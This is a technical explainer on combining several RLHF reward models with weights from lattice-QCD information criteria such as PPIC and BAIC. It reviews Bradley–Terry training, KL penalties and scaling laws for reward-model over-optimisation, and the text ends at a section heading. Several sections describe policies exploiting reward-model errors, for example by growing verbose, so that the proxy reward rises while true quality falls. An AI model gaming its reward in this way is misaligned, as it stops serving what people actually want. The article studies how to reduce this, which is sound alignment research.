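# Weighting reward models by predictive fit: information criteria, over-optimisation and the missing true model

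## Reward models, over-optimisation and the idea of weighting

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response to a prompt. Developers of language models fit it to human judgements and then use it in place of human judges, because training a language model by trial and error takes far more judgements than people can give. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its well-known weakness is that a reward model fitted to limited data contains errors, and a language model trained hard to maximise its scores ends up producing the responses that those errors favour.

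One way to avoid relying on a single reward model is to train several and combine them, giving most of the weight to those expected to predict new human judgements best. Physicists who fit many competing formulas to the same data already weight their fits this way. Whether this works for reward models depends on how they learn and how they fail.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference data mostly consists of comparisons, since people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Models were asked who the South African president is. One answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred that answer. The record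 contains the prompt, both responses and the annotator's choice, but no grade for either response.

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring response $a$ to response $b$, given prompt $x$, a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

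$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The function $r$ is usually itself a language model. Developers take a pretrained model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

Training then adjusts $r$ until the observed choices look as probable as possible. The measure is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. If the reward model puts $a$ one point ahead and the annotator agrees, the log score is $\log 0.73$, or about −0.31. If the annotator disagrees, it is −1.31. A model that knows nothing and always answers 50% gets −0.69 every time. With $M$ comparisons, in which $y^w_i$ is the preferred and $y^l_i$ the rejected response, training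 minimises the average log score with its sign reversed, the log loss:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y^w_i) - r(x_i,y^l_i)\big).$$

The same number, computed on comparisons that played no part in the training, measures how well a reward model predicts.

This formula depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding an amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$ changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, even if the amount varies from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore identify only reward differences within a prompt, as Liu and colleagues point out. A score of 2.1 has no meaning by itself, and two reward models with identical predictions can differ by any amount in the overall level of reward they give a prompt's responses.

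Developers still train reward models this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers a production chat system, describes Bradley–Terry models that started from a 70-billion-parameter language model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the loss above and describes preference data as noisy and often based on the verdicts of AI judges, despite the "human feedback" in RLHF's name.

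### Two ways of optimising a reward

The policy is the language model being trained, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The simplest way to raise the policy's reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters. Reinforcement learning instead changes those parameters step by step so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

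Both move the output away from what the starting model $\pi_0$ would have produced, and the usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-n, the standard formula is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.4 nats for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand.

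In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a penalty for this distance. They maximise the expected reward minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the distance costs. The best possible policy for that objective has a closed form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

The amount $c(x)$ drops out here as well, because it multiplies the probability of every response to a prompt by the same factor, but errors that differ between responses remain. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. The resulting policy is the one the true reward would have given, with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$ and the probabilities then rescaled to sum to one. Small errors that hardly matter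 under a strong penalty (large $\lambda$) can therefore dominate under a weak one. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, the probability of that response relative to a correctly scored one rises by a factor of 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$ and by a factor of 55 when $\lambda = 0.25$.

These formulas describe an ideal optimiser, and some real optimisers come closer to it than others. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the highest reward attainable at each KL distance for a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout, though at the largest distances it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt. Three common training algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard choice in RLHF, stayed well below the limit.

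### Over-optimisation and the gold-reward experiments

Over-optimisation means pushing the learned reward so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the typical case, in which the training run looks healthy and its reward keeps climbing while separate evaluations peak and then decline. A familiar symptom is verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than before.

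Measuring the effect with people is expensive because it requires fresh judgements at every stage of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against a small model and measured the gold reward throughout. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is larger to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture.

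One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n with a reward model of 12 million parameters chose these answers:

| Samples drawn | Answer chosen | Learned reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
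| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The learned reward can only go up as the sample grows. The gold reward wanders. On a single question it may even recover, as it does here with the pothole, but averaged over many questions it follows a smooth curve that rises and then falls. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these forms:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

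The coefficients differ between the two methods, but in both $\alpha$ governs the early gains and $\beta$ the later losses. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The form of the best-of-n curve came from data up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then successfully predicted results up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero and probably fails for very small distances.

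Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to optimisation producing responses unlike those in the training data. The patterns that the reward model learned no longer hold for these responses. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the model will keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Random noise in the learned reward would not be enough to cause the fall. If the learned reward were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then selecting on it would partly select for noise. The gold reward would rise by less than the learned reward, but it would still rise.

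Larger reward models did better. With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters, roughly as its logarithm, and in reinforcement learning the improvement came entirely from $\beta$. More data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, although the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. One trained on 2,000 had a validation loss of 0.686, against 0.693 for a coin flip. Training four times on the same comparisons reduced the loss to 0.684, while training on 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

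The KL penalty made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would, but did not improve the gold reward at a given KL distance. The experimenters warned that this result could depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n to make the same progress, so a distance of 10 nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

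These early experiments used GPT-3 models and noiseless labels, and their gold reward was a learned model. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is that the experiments leave out another source of error, the possible difference between the labels people give and what people want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of the amount of training data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold reward with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew very slowly, in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

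Their theoretical argument for this shape is short. Treat the gold rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and carry no information about any other. If a fraction $p$ of responses suits a given prompt, the optimiser has about $2pM$ informed options, and the best of $m$ normal draws beats the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. A separate argument limits the gain from a KL budget $K$ to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together they give

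$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

On this account, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, and a larger increase risks over-optimisation.

Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, which the theory represents only through $p$, so the case for the theory depends on how well it fits the experiments. On the main point, the fit is good. For the smallest reward models with noiseless labels, the square-root-logarithmic curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57% for growth in proportion to $M$. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%. The pattern also held with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. A 500-fold increase in data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by a factor of only 1.4. Reducing over-optimisation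 by adding comparisons therefore takes a great many of them, which makes it attractive to get more out of the comparisons one already has.

### The proposal

The idea is to train several reward models $r_1, \dots, r_J$ on the available judgements, varying, for instance, their size or the language model they start from. This finite list is the candidate set. The next step is to estimate how well each candidate would predict new human judgements, as measured by the log score, and to convert these estimates into weights $w_1, \dots, w_J$ that are at least zero and sum to one. The policy is then optimised against the combined reward $R(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\, r_j(x,y)$. The suggested way of making the estimates comes from *Improved information criteria for Bayesian model averaging in lattice field theory* (Neil and Sitison, 2022). Lattice field theory computes the behaviour of quantum fields on a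 grid of points, and Bayesian model averaging combines the answers of competing models in proportion to each model's estimated probability. Neil and Sitison compared criteria for setting such weights and favoured the posterior predictive information criterion (PPIC).

The proposal involves two claims. The first is that the weighted combination predicts new judgements better than a single reward model or a plain average. Held-out comparisons are enough to test this, without any optimisation. The second is that a policy can be optimised further against the combined reward before its true quality falls. Testing this requires optimising a policy and then evaluating it with a gold reward or human judges.

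Reward models that predict comparisons well can still be exploited. If every candidate overrates long answers and the comparisons contain few very long ones, the policy will drift towards length even if the weights are the best possible for comparisons of that kind. Gao and colleagues offer some hope, having found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever mix of size and data produced the loss. However, *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that ensembles with simpler weights reduce the exploitation of reward models without eliminating it.

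No published work appears to have used the PPIC to weight reward models, so the proposed transfer from physics has not been tested directly. Other work shares parts of the idea. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims to represent people who disagree by building a mixture of reward models one at a time, giving each new model the weight that most reduces the remaining error on preference data. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) sets weights in proportion to accuracy on validation comparisons, but it weights the reference models that a policy should stay close to, rather than reward models. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) is perhaps the nearest in form. It takes a weighted sum of 20 reward heads on one shared network, and a second network,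 trained on a fifth of the data, sets the weights for each input.

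## How lattice field theory weights competing models

In lattice field theory, physicists generate random samples, called configurations, of the quantum fields on a grid and calculate the properties of particles from averages over them. Most of this work concerns quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and gluons.

To find a particle's mass, they compute the correlation between the fields at two times that lie $t$ steps apart. Theory fixes the form of this correlation function as a sum of infinitely many decaying exponentials:

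$$C(t) = \sum_{m=0}^{\infty} A_m e^{-E_m t}, \qquad E_0 < E_1 < E_2 < \dots$$

The lowest energy, $E_0$, is the energy of the ground state, which equals the particle's mass when the particle is at rest. The other terms come from excited states and decay faster.

Analysts can't fit infinitely many terms to a few dozen noisy points, so they have to truncate. They can fit a single exponential and ignore the early times, where excited states still contribute. Starting the fit too early lets these states distort the estimate of $E_0$, while starting too late leaves little signal and increases the error. A second exponential allows an earlier start, but it adds two parameters and makes the fit less stable. Analysts long picked the starting time, $t_{\min}$, by hand. They face similar choices when they extrapolate to a grid of zero spacing, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Neil (2024),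 in *Bayesian model averaging*, cites a calculation for the muon's magnetic moment with 2,160 variations of the fit.

A cautious way to allow for such choices is to quote the full difference between plausible fits as an extra error. Jay and Neil (2020), in *Bayesian model averaging for analysis of lattice field theory results*, consider this crude and often too conservative, and set out a weighted average instead. Lattice groups had averaged fits before, often with improvised weights. By Neil's account, a 2015 paper was the first in the field to use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which most later methods build on.

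### The average and its error

Suppose that fit $j$ estimates a quantity such as the ground-state energy as $f_j$, with standard error $\sigma_j$, and has weight $w_j$. The averaged estimate and its variance are

$$\langle f\rangle=\sum_j w_j f_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\underbrace{\sum_j w_j\,\sigma_j^2}_{\text{statistical error}}+\underbrace{\sum_j w_j\,(f_j-\langle f\rangle)^2}_{\text{spread between models}}.$$

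The statistical part of the error comes from limited data and would remain even if the analyst knew the right model. The spread is large when fits with appreciable weight disagree, but even a small weight can matter. For example, if a rival fit has a weight of 5% and the same standard error as the leading fit, but lies three standard errors away, the total error is about a fifth larger than the leading fit's own.

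These formulas require $f$ to mean the same thing in every model, as a particle's mass does whether the fit has one exponential or two. Reward models have no such common parameter, but they all predict the outcomes of the same comparisons.

### From a distance to a weight

Neil and Sitison derive the weights from the KL divergence, which here measures how far a model's forecast lies from the distribution that generated the data. Let $p^*$ be that unknown distribution, $z$ a new observation from it, and $p_M(z)$ the probability that model $M$ gives to $z$. Then

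$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_M)=\mathbb{E}_z[\log p^*(z)]-\mathbb{E}_z[\log p_M(z)].$$

The first term is the same for every model, so the model closest to the truth has the highest $\mathbb{E}_z[\log p_M(z)]$, its average log score on new data.

A model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ does not yet give a single forecast. It gives a different one, $p(z\mid\theta)$, for each setting of the parameters, so the analyst has to decide how to remove $\theta$. A Bayesian fit to the data $y=(y_1,\dots,y_N)$ produces a best-fitting value $\theta^*$ and a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible the other values remain. With $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ for an average over the posterior, the options are:

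| Way of removing the parameters | Score for a new observation | Resulting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Plug in the best fit | $\log p(z\mid\theta^*)$ | Bayesian Akaike information criterion (BAIC) |
| Average the log | $\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p(z\mid\theta)]$ | Bayesian predictive information criterion (BPIC) |
| Take the log of the average | $\log \mathbb{E}_\theta[p(z\mid\theta)]$ | Posterior predictive information criterion (PPIC) |

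The PPIC takes the logarithm of the posterior predictive distribution, which is the model's forecast for new data averaged over the parameter values that remain plausible after fitting.

The order of averaging and taking logs matters. Suppose two parameter values are equally plausible, and one gives the next observation a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average of the logs is −1.20, while the log of the average is $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. By Jensen's inequality, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, so for any given model the PPIC's forecast is at least as close to the truth as the BPIC's. Neil and Sitison count this in the PPIC's favour. However, the argument does not cover the BAIC's plug-in forecast, and it concerns exact divergences, whereas analysts have only estimates from finite samples. Experiments are needed to show which criterion gives the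 better weights in practice.

To estimate these scores without access to $p^*$, the analyst can use the observations already in hand. But the fit has adapted $\theta$ to those same observations, so the result is too favourable. An information criterion corrects for this. It is −2 times the total log score on the old data plus a penalty, and lower values are better. For a model with $k$ parameters,

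$$\mathrm{BAIC}=-2\log p(y\mid\theta^*)+2k,\qquad \mathrm{PPIC}=-2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid y)+2k,$$

where $p(y_i\mid y)$ is the posterior predictive probability of observation $i$. With weak priors, the BPIC is close to $-2\log p(y\mid\theta^*)+3k$. The additional $k$ arises because the other plausible parameter values fit the data less well than $\theta^*$ does. In a least-squares fit, $-2\log p(y\mid\theta^*)$ reduces to the familiar $\chi^2$, the squared distance between curve and data in units of the measurement error, plus a constant.

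The PPIC is harder to compute because it needs an integral over the parameters for every observation. Neil and Sitison replace these integrals with an approximation that becomes exact for large samples, and in their checks it gave practically the same results as numerical integration. The PPIC also needs the individual observations, so it can't be computed from the averages alone. The better-known WAIC starts from the same sum but corrects it differently.

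Minus half the criterion estimates the log of the probability that the model would give to a fresh data set of the same size. Exponentiating this and applying Bayes' rule gives the weight:

$$w_j=\frac{p(M_j)\,e^{-\mathrm{IC}_j/2}}{\sum_l p(M_l)\,e^{-\mathrm{IC}_l/2}}.$$

With equal prior probabilities $p(M_j)$, a lead of 2 in the criterion gives a model 2.7 times the weight of its rival, and a lead of 10 gives it 148 times the weight. Neil and Sitison recommend equal priors because the penalty already favours simple models. They make an exception for families of near-identical models, which would otherwise get too much combined weight because there are many of them. Ten reward models that differ only in their random seed would cause the same problem in a candidate set.

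Textbook Bayesian model averaging instead uses the likelihood averaged over the prior, that is, over the parameter values considered plausible before the fit. Lattice priors are often little more than wide ranges that help the fit converge, so arbitrarily widening a range can determine the weights. Statisticians call a related problem the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. The lattice criteria avoid this problem by evaluating each model after it has been fitted to the data, which is also how one would want to evaluate a reward model.

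### What the penalty assumes

The term $2k$ is a special case of a more general correction. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameter value with the best average score on new data, and let $\delta=\theta^*-\theta_0$ be the error in the fitted value. Two matrices describe the situation near $\theta_0$:

$$I=\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\nabla\log p(z\mid\theta)\,\nabla\log p(z\mid\theta)^{\mathsf T}\right],\qquad J=-\,\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\nabla\nabla^{\mathsf T}\log p(z\mid\theta)\right].$$

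$J$ is the curvature of the average log score at the best parameter values, which measures how quickly the score falls as the parameters move away from them. $I$ measures how much the gradient of the log score with respect to the parameters varies from one observation to the next.

On the data used for the fit, $\theta^*$ scores better than $\theta_0$ by about $\tfrac12 N\delta^{\mathsf T}J\delta$, because it sits at the peak for that sample. On $N$ new observations it scores worse than $\theta_0$ by about the same amount. The old data therefore overstate the log score by $N\delta^{\mathsf T}J\delta$. Over repeated samples, $\delta$ has covariance $J^{-1}IJ^{-1}/N$, so the average overstatement is $\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}I)$. Doubling this to match the factor of −2 gives the Takeuchi information criterion (TIC):

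$$\mathrm{TIC}=-2\log p(y\mid\theta^*)+2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}I).$$

A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces $p^*$ exactly. In that case $I$ and $J$ are equal in large samples, so $J^{-1}I$ is the identity matrix, its trace is the number of parameters $k$, and the penalty becomes $2k$. Otherwise, the trace can be larger or smaller than $k$.

For example, suppose a one-parameter model describes the data as a bell curve with an unknown mean and a variance of 1, while the true variance is 3. Then $J=1$ and $I=3$, so the right penalty is 6, but the parameter count gives 2. Using the parameter count would make this model's weight too large by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to a correctly specified rival. The PPIC has the same problem, because Neil and Sitison replace the term $2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^{-1}I)$ in its general form with $2k$ in their working formulas.

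Jay and Neil justify replacing the trace with $k$ by arguing that in lattice gauge theory "the assumption of correct specification is likely to hold." The sum of exponentials follows from very general properties of the theory, and the extrapolations rely on well-established approximate theories. When a model of this kind fails to fit, physicists have reason to suspect the simulation. Jay and Neil add that the choice between $k$ and the trace hardly matters for models that obviously fail, because their $\chi^2$ rules them out anyway. The choice matters most where little is known about the true model, as is usually the case with human preferences.

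Estimates of $I$ and $J$ can also be numerically unstable, particularly in small samples. When they are, Neil and Sitison recommend using the parameter count $k$ instead, even if the true model is not among the candidates. They suggest adding candidates to reduce the resulting bias.

### Six polynomials

Neil and Sitison first tried the criteria on artificial data with a known answer. The true curve was a quadratic,

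$$f(x)=1.80-0.53\left(\tfrac{x}{16}\right)+0.31\left(\tfrac{x}{16}\right)^2,$$

sampled 160 times at $x=1,\dots,15$ with random noise as large as the signal. They fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 5 and asked each for the intercept, whose true value is 1.80. In the table below, $\Delta$ is the difference between a model's BAIC and the lowest BAIC, 19.17. Subtracting the lowest value first leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the exponentials within a convenient range.

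| Degree | Intercept | $\chi^2$ | $k$ | BAIC | $e^{-\Delta/2}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.587 ± 0.032 | 28.85 | 1 | 30.85 | 0.003 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.803 ± 0.067 | 15.17 | 2 | 19.17 | 1.000 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.89 ± 0.11 | 14.23 | 3 | 20.23 | 0.589 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2.01 ± 0.16 | 12.88 | 4 | 20.88 | 0.425 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.98 ± 0.17 | 12.23 | 5 | 22.22 | 0.218 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.94 ± 0.18 | 11.79 | 6 | 23.79 | 0.099 | 0.04 |

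The exponentials add up to 2.33, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The weighted average of the intercepts is 1.88 from these rounded figures (Neil and Sitison report 1.89). The variance formula gives a statistical error of 0.12 and a spread between models of 0.08. Because the variances add, the total error is 0.14.

The linear model gets the most weight, although it is wrong. Adding the quadratic term lowers $\chi^2$ by only 0.94, less than the 2-point penalty for an extra parameter. The curvature is too small to detect at this sample size, since the fitted quadratic coefficient is 0.44 ± 0.46. In a similar test with different random data, Jay and Neil also found the linear model slightly ahead, by 0.33 to 0.31. With 5,120 samples, however, the quadratic model got the most weight. Higher-degree polynomials always keep some weight, because each contains the quadratic as a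 special case.

The average is consistent with the true intercept, about 0.6 of its standard error away, but it is no more accurate than the individual models. The linear model, though wrong, happens to come closest to 1.80, and the correct quadratic has an error of 0.11, compared with 0.14 for the average. The average has the larger error because we don't know which model is right.

The PPIC gave the same weights as the BAIC to two decimal places, and the average was 1.88 ± 0.14. The BPIC, which has a heavier penalty, gave the linear model a weight of 0.61, and the average was 1.85 ± 0.12. The three criteria are equivalent for large samples only in the terms that grow with sample size, so the BPIC's stronger preference for the simpler of two models that both contain the truth persists however large the sample is.

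### A price for discarded data

When the choice of data is part of the fit, dropping points has to cost something. The $\chi^2$ covers only the points that remain, and it would be lowest for a fit to almost nothing. Jay and Neil solve this by imagining a "perfect" model for the dropped points, with one parameter for each, which passes through all of them exactly. It adds nothing to $\chi^2$, but its parameters incur the usual penalty:

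$$\mathrm{BAIC}=\chi^2+2k+2n_{\text{cut}},$$

where $n_{\text{cut}}$ is the number of dropped points. The PPIC's penalty is almost the same, and the BPIC's is 3 per point. Nobody has to construct the perfect model, since only the number of its parameters enters the formula.

Other physicists use a penalty of 1 per dropped point instead of 2, following a 2021 calculation by the Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal collaboration. In a good fit, each point adds 1 to $\chi^2$ on average, so dropping a point lowers $\chi^2$ by as much as a penalty of 1 adds back, and the criterion on average doesn't favour keeping good data over dropping them. With a penalty of 2, dropping five good points reduces a model's weight to about 8% of what it was.

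Neil and Sitison (2023), in *Model averaging approaches to data subset selection*, argue that the lower penalty for cutting data rests on an invalid comparison between forecasts of different numbers of points. Forecasting fewer points is easier, so a cut can reduce the KL divergence just as a better model would. They found that the lower penalty still gives correct averages, but often with larger errors and no compensating reduction in bias. In Jay and Neil's tests on an artificial correlation function, removing the penalty greatly increased the error.

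The same rule applies to any comparison of predictive scores, including those of reward models. If each candidate's score leaves out the preference comparisons it predicts poorly, the totals no longer measure the same thing.

### Noisy exponentials

The PPIC's advantage appears when some of the data are mostly noise. Neil and Sitison generated artificial correlation functions from two exponentials,

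$$f(t)=2.0\,e^{-0.80t}+10.4\,e^{-1.16t},\qquad t=1,\dots,31,$$

and fitted a single exponential, with every starting time from 1 to 28. The aim was to recover the lower energy, 0.80. Early starts suffer from the second exponential and late ones from a lack of signal.

With 30 samples and noise proportional to the signal, the BAIC and PPIC performed identically. The harder test used 200 samples with much smaller proportional noise, plus a constant noise floor of $10^{-5}$. From about $t=16$, the signal in a single sample is smaller than this floor. Neil and Sitison ran the test on four random data sets, and the PPIC consistently gave a better estimate and error than the BAIC. The BPIC reported the smallest errors, but its estimates were often far from 0.80, because its heavy penalty for dropped points favoured fits that started too early.

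Neil and Sitison attribute the PPIC's success to its treatment of individual observations. In a least-squares fit, the BAIC depends on the data only through their averages. The PPIC scores each observation separately, which lowers the weight of fits whose poorly determined parameters predict the observations badly. That is encouraging for preference data, where a large share of the labels may be noise. Still, the evidence consists of four runs with one kind of noise, and Neil and Sitison describe the noise model as unrealistic. They also advise against relying on any criterion to deal with pure noise. It is better to discard the points where the signal is too weak before the analysis, and removing them this way carries no penalty.

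### An infinite truth and a stalled error

The last test used real lattice data, a correlation function for the nucleon (a proton or neutron) from 615 configurations. The results resembled those for the artificial data. The BAIC and PPIC agreed closely, with slightly smaller errors for the PPIC. In small subsets, the BPIC's estimates differed significantly from those for the full data. The weights had several peaks at different starting times with only 40 configurations, but with all 615 they concentrated at the earliest starting time for which a single exponential still fitted well.

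The true model here is an infinite sum of exponentials, so it is never strictly in the candidate set, however many terms the analyst allows. Neil and Sitison do not regard this as a serious problem, because with enough terms the part left out is exponentially small at any given sample size and starting time. The penalty's assumption that the candidate set contains the true model is false, but the analyst can always reduce the resulting error by adding another term.

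Neil and Sitison also found that, with only single-exponential fits, the error of the averaged energy did not shrink when they increased the data from 320 to 615 configurations. More precise data expose the excited states at later times, which leaves fewer starting times at which one exponential is adequate. The average then has to rely on fits to the noisier late data. Adding two-exponential fits reduced the error. They conclude that an error that stops shrinking as data are added indicates an incomplete set of candidate models.

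The signal is useful but unreliable in both directions. In the artificial test, the error did not fall steadily even for two-exponential fits, although the two-exponential model was exactly right. Neil and Sitison explain that the candidate set is discrete, so weight can jump from one fit to another as data accumulate. The error can also shrink around a wrong value if every candidate lacks the same component and goes wrong in the same way, because the fits then agree with one another. This second case is more worrying for reward models, because candidates trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors.

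### Lattice practice since 2024

Later calculations routinely average over models, usually with criteria simpler than the PPIC. *Hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon $g-2$ from lattice QCD* (2024) uses BAIC weights for several contributions to the muon's magnetic moment. Where two contributions depend on the same modelling choice, it makes the cautious assumption that their model errors are fully correlated. *High-Precision Scale Setting with the Omega-Baryon Mass and Gradient Flow* (2025) uses the BAIC with a penalty of 2 per dropped point and reports the statistical error and the spread separately. In *Radiative decays of the $h_c$ meson from lattice QCD* (2026), the average over different time windows and formulas is slightly below the single best fit, because some fits with less weight give lower values.

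In his 2024 talk, Neil recommended the PPIC in general but added that there is "nothing wrong with AIC."

Some work still allows a smaller penalty for dropped points or the conservative error. *The ratio of gradient-flow scales $\sqrt{t_0}/w_0$ in $2+1$ flavor lattice QCD* (2026) offers a choice between the TIC and an AIC with a penalty of 1 per dropped point. It also describes an alternative in which the total error is the largest difference between any two models, similar to the practice Jay and Neil wanted to replace.

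The spread between models can reveal little about a fault they all share. In *$\eta$, $\eta^\prime$ mesons from lattice QCD in fully physical conditions* (2025), the models gave very similar masses for the η′ meson, but they all tended to overfit the data. The quality of the individual fits revealed this tendency.

The most recent criticism concerns how analysts apply the AIC to correlated data. A least-squares fit to such data requires inverting the covariance matrix, and estimates of that matrix from few configurations are often too unstable to invert. Analysts therefore alter the matrix, for example by raising its smallest eigenvalues. *A regularization-independent Information Criterion for correlated data* (Laudicina, 2026) shows that the version of the AIC usually used for these fits then penalises the alteration. On a nucleon correlation function from 209 configurations, that version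 differed from the standard AIC by up to about 55 points. It selected a single exponential starting at $t=24$, while the standard AIC selected two exponentials starting at $t=10$, and its error on the energy was more than one and a half times as large. Laudicina's corrected criterion made the same selection as the standard AIC. A model's weight can thus depend on a detail of the fitting procedure that has no bearing on how well the model predicts.

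Laudicina also uses a practical rule, discarding any fit with a p-value below 0.05 and treating the others as correctly specified. This removes models that clearly fail, but passing is weak evidence that a model contains the truth. In the polynomial example, the linear model was wrong but had a Q-value (the Bayesian counterpart of a p-value) of 0.44.

### Different aims in machine learning

Neil and Sitison insist on criteria without asymptotic bias, meaning bias that remains however large the sample becomes. If the weights have no such bias and each model estimates its parameters consistently, the averaged parameter has none either. This is the right goal for physicists, who want the value of a physical constant, get their models from theory and can in principle generate as many configurations as they need. Neil and Sitison do not claim that their priorities suit every field. In machine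 learning, they write, the space of models is "much less well-understood" and the usual aim is to predict new data. They suggest that accepting some bias to reduce variance often works better there.

The difference in aims makes the lattice criteria easier to apply to reward models in one respect. The criteria estimate the average log score on new data only as a step towards a physical constant, but for a reward model the score on new comparisons is directly useful, and nobody needs the parameters to have true values. The penalty is harder to carry over. Neil cautions that methods other than $\chi^2$ fits need their own bias correction. This applies to reward models because developers fit them with a logistic loss and often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, whereas the derivations of both $2k$ and the Takeuchi correction assume a fully optimised fit.

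## Scoring a reward model's predictive fit

Most parts of a lattice analysis have a direct counterpart in reward modelling, but one has none:

| In a lattice analysis | In reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Correlation function from one configuration | One labelled comparison |
| Fit function, such as a sum of exponentials | Reward network |
| Energies and amplitudes | Network weights |
| $\chi^2$ of the fit | −2 times the total log score |
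| Choice of starting time and number of exponentials | Choice of network size and starting language model |
| Physical parameter common to all fits | None |

Reward networks have no common parameter like the ground-state energy. Even if two of them have the same architecture, a weight in one has no particular relation to the corresponding weight in the other, so one averages the whole reward functions instead. The combined reward $R(x,y)$ and the disagreement between the candidates each have a value for every prompt $x$ and response $y$.

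This is a more demanding use of the weights than in a lattice analysis, because they come from a limited set of comparisons but apply to every response the policy might produce. Two reward models can make identical predictions for all the available comparisons but disagree about a response unlike any in that set, and no score computed on those comparisons can show which model is right.

### The PPIC for a Bradley–Terry model

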